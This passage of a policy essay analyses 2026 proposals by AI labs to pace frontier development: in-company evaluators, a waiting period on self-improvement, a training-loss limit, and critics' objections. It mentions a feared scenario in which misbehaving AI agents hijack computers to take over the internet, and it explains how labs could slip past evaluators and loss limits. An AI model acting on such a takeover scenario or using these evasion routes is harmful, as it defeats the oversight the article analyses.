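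Staff took up the idea in late July in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed it, including Amodei and several chief scientists (The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026)). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter did not bind any company to slow down.

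Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer everyone to go slower. Altman had begun to talk in similar terms, saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could protect itself against new capabilities. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September.

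Amodei published his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September, the day after that report. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that misbehaved as OpenAI's had in July could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

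He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed with the call to slow down and promised that OpenAI would do the same with evaluators. Neither man promised to slow down by a particular amount.

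OpenAI had promised in its charter to assist a careful rival that was close to AGI. Under Amodei's plan, every lab keeps its own project and all of them slow down together. This plan is easier for a chief executive to accept, but it works only if the labs can check on one another.

Amodei also wrote that calls to slow AI in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. He compared studying the dangers of those weak models to trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". This is a problem for his defence of holding back Claude in 2022, which he said had gained the world a few months. If safety researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, they would have gained little from a few extra months with an even weaker one. He could reply that starting the race later also delays every later stage, including the one where research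 is most useful. That is true only if rivals did not make up the lost months afterwards, and nobody knows whether they did.

He now thinks the danger could fall greatly if models took an extra year or two to reach critical levels of capability, which is much longer than Anthropic's six-week delay.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came four days after the letter in which Zarkesh asked Anthropic to support a shared limit even if it lost its lead. The letter can't have caused the training delay, which had begun earlier in the month. In the essay, Amodei moved his emphasis from voluntary agreement to law and set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to control the general pace of development.

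Altman and Brockman published their own essay a few hours later. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covers both announcements. They wanted limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improved. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Webtekno observed that, unlike Amodei, they proposed no mechanism to enforce any of this.

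### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei models the evaluators on bank supervisors, whom regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's staff. An evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have roughly the access of an employee. It could examine a lab's finished models and how the lab trains them, report incidents, and check whether the lab was keeping its promises. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that evaluators could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

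This would address the problem that made Anthropic's caution fail in 2022, because an evaluator could confirm to other labs that a company was holding back a strong model or had not started a postponed training run. METR began work at Anthropic after an agreement in October, and in November it published a finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The finding is useful to the public and to rivals, and a company worried only about its image might have preferred to keep it private.

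A lab could still evade the evaluators by deciding what they see. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee would get, because they also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's new restricted clusters keep its most sensitive models in a few closely guarded places to protect them from theft, but an evaluator without access to those places misses the work that matters most.

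The comparison with banks also leaves out that bank supervisors are effective because they work for a regulator with legal powers. METR can report that a lab has broken a promise but cannot make it stop. Amodei's proposed law would let a regulator block a release, or even internal training, if the risk was unacceptable. Mowshowitz doubts that written risk reports would achieve much by themselves, since a company could satisfy the letter of almost any requirement if it wanted to.

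### A waiting period for new models

Amodei proposed a waiting period for self-improvement. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use it to develop future models, although they may use it for safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every company and to let an agency extend it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

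If a lab finished a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of research for about 12% of the time before the next one arrived. A 60-day wait would keep it out for half of the four months, and a 90-day wait for three-quarters. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so the rule slows the cycle without stopping it.

An evaluator with access to a lab's records could check which model its researchers had used on a given day, but would find it harder to check what the work was for. Much research makes models both safer and more capable, as RLHF did, so a lab could describe a project as safety work to avoid the wait. The lab could also release many small improvements and argue that none of them advanced the frontier.

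### A limit based on training loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's main proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on training loss and promise not to pass the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

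The loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. At each step the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, without the minus sign, and a lower number means better predictions. The last column below shows OpenAI's figures converted back into a typical probability, assuming they use natural logarithms.

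| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major new mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further leaps | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small gains in prediction have therefore accompanied large gains in ability. The step from 0.76 to the top of the range is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki doesn't know which new abilities will appear there and thinks labs may not yet be testing for them, which is why he bases a limit on loss and not only on tests of known dangers. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027.

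A limit on loss applies no matter how a lab reached its result. Tenobrus, who works at METR, thought it was a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because AI seems to be speeding up research largely by getting more out of the same chips (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

But the figures are hard to compare because models split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 160. A model that divides the passage into 200 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 250 has a loss of 0.64. If training had to stop once loss fell below 0.70 per token, only the second would have to stop. A lab could exploit this by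 using longer tokens, since dividing the passage into 160 would raise its loss per token to 1.00. Measuring loss per character would prevent this particular workaround.

Other problems would remain. A lab could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then teach the model to reason at length, which Pachocki concedes can greatly improve its abilities without lowering its loss. The lab could also exclude the kind of text used for the measurement from training, so that the model looks less capable than it is. OpenAI took its own figures from its private codebase, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them.

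Evaluators inside the labs could solve part of this by keeping a secret set of texts and testing every company's models on it. They would also have a definite limit to enforce, which Amodei's September proposal lacked. According to NDTV Profit, he has also favoured checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain capability could go no further until its developer showed it was safe. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer on this than their separate essays suggest. However, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the loss limit, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* could not find comparable figures from other labs.

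### Who objected

President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that supports internal controls and outside auditors. Yet his administration had already suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, using more force than any rival lab could. Fortune described these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. Trump's government was therefore willing to stop a model it considered dangerous, but not to slow the industry.

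Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security. His example shows that a company can delay a model without a treaty, but it doesn't address the case that worries Amodei, where a company wants to wait and fears that a rival won't.

China is the hardest problem for Amodei's argument. He puts the leading American labs no more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and thinks an extra year or two would make AI much safer. If only American labs took that time, they would lose their whole lead. He wants to keep that lead by restricting chip exports to China while also seeking an agreement. He still rejects a full pause as impractical and undesirable. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and complains that Amodei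 does not say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it.

Antitrust law creates a problem even among American companies. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look like that. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may discourage even clearly beneficial cooperation on safety. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the problem. This is one reason Amodei wants the government to host talks among the companies or grant limited exemptions. A law that binds every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

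Some critics suspected that the leading labs wanted rules to protect their own position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the rules, so the incumbents would end up writing them. He also complained that Amodei had a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who would regulate it. The timing encouraged suspicion, because Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from its share sale less than two weeks before the second essay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay appeared, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, though shares move for many reasons.

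OpenAI also had a commercial reason to slow down in September. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing training could free some chips for paying users. This makes the pause weaker evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice for safety, though it doesn't show that the safety reasons were false.

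Whether a common limit favours the leaders depends on its form. A 60-day wait for every lab at the same stage leaves the gaps between them roughly unchanged, but if labs have to stop at a fixed level of capability, the leader gets there first and waits while the others catch up. OpenAI proposed a capability limit and published figures that help rivals judge its position, so the charge of self-interest is weak against that proposal. The charge is stronger against the draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October. Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

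### Whether rivals slowed down

OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, and went further than Anthropic by publishing its training losses. These responses concern openness rather than speed. OpenAI's big pauses followed its own security failures, and two of them began before Amodei's first essay or had other causes. No lab has said it postponed a model because another lab had done so.

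Two of the leading labs announced pauses without persuading Google to stop launching products. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November and said that the last ranked first on an index of programming agents. These releases don't show that Google sped up to take advantage of the others' delays, because it had probably begun training the first of the models before Amodei published anything.

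It is too early to tell whether rivals will respond by hurrying or waiting, because Anthropic announced its training delay only on 30 November and a response would take more than a few days to show. The company has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a lab with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in that time. Anthropic's current RSP does not commit it to wait if it lacks a significant lead over a close rival with weaker safeguards, so a longer delay would again be voluntary.
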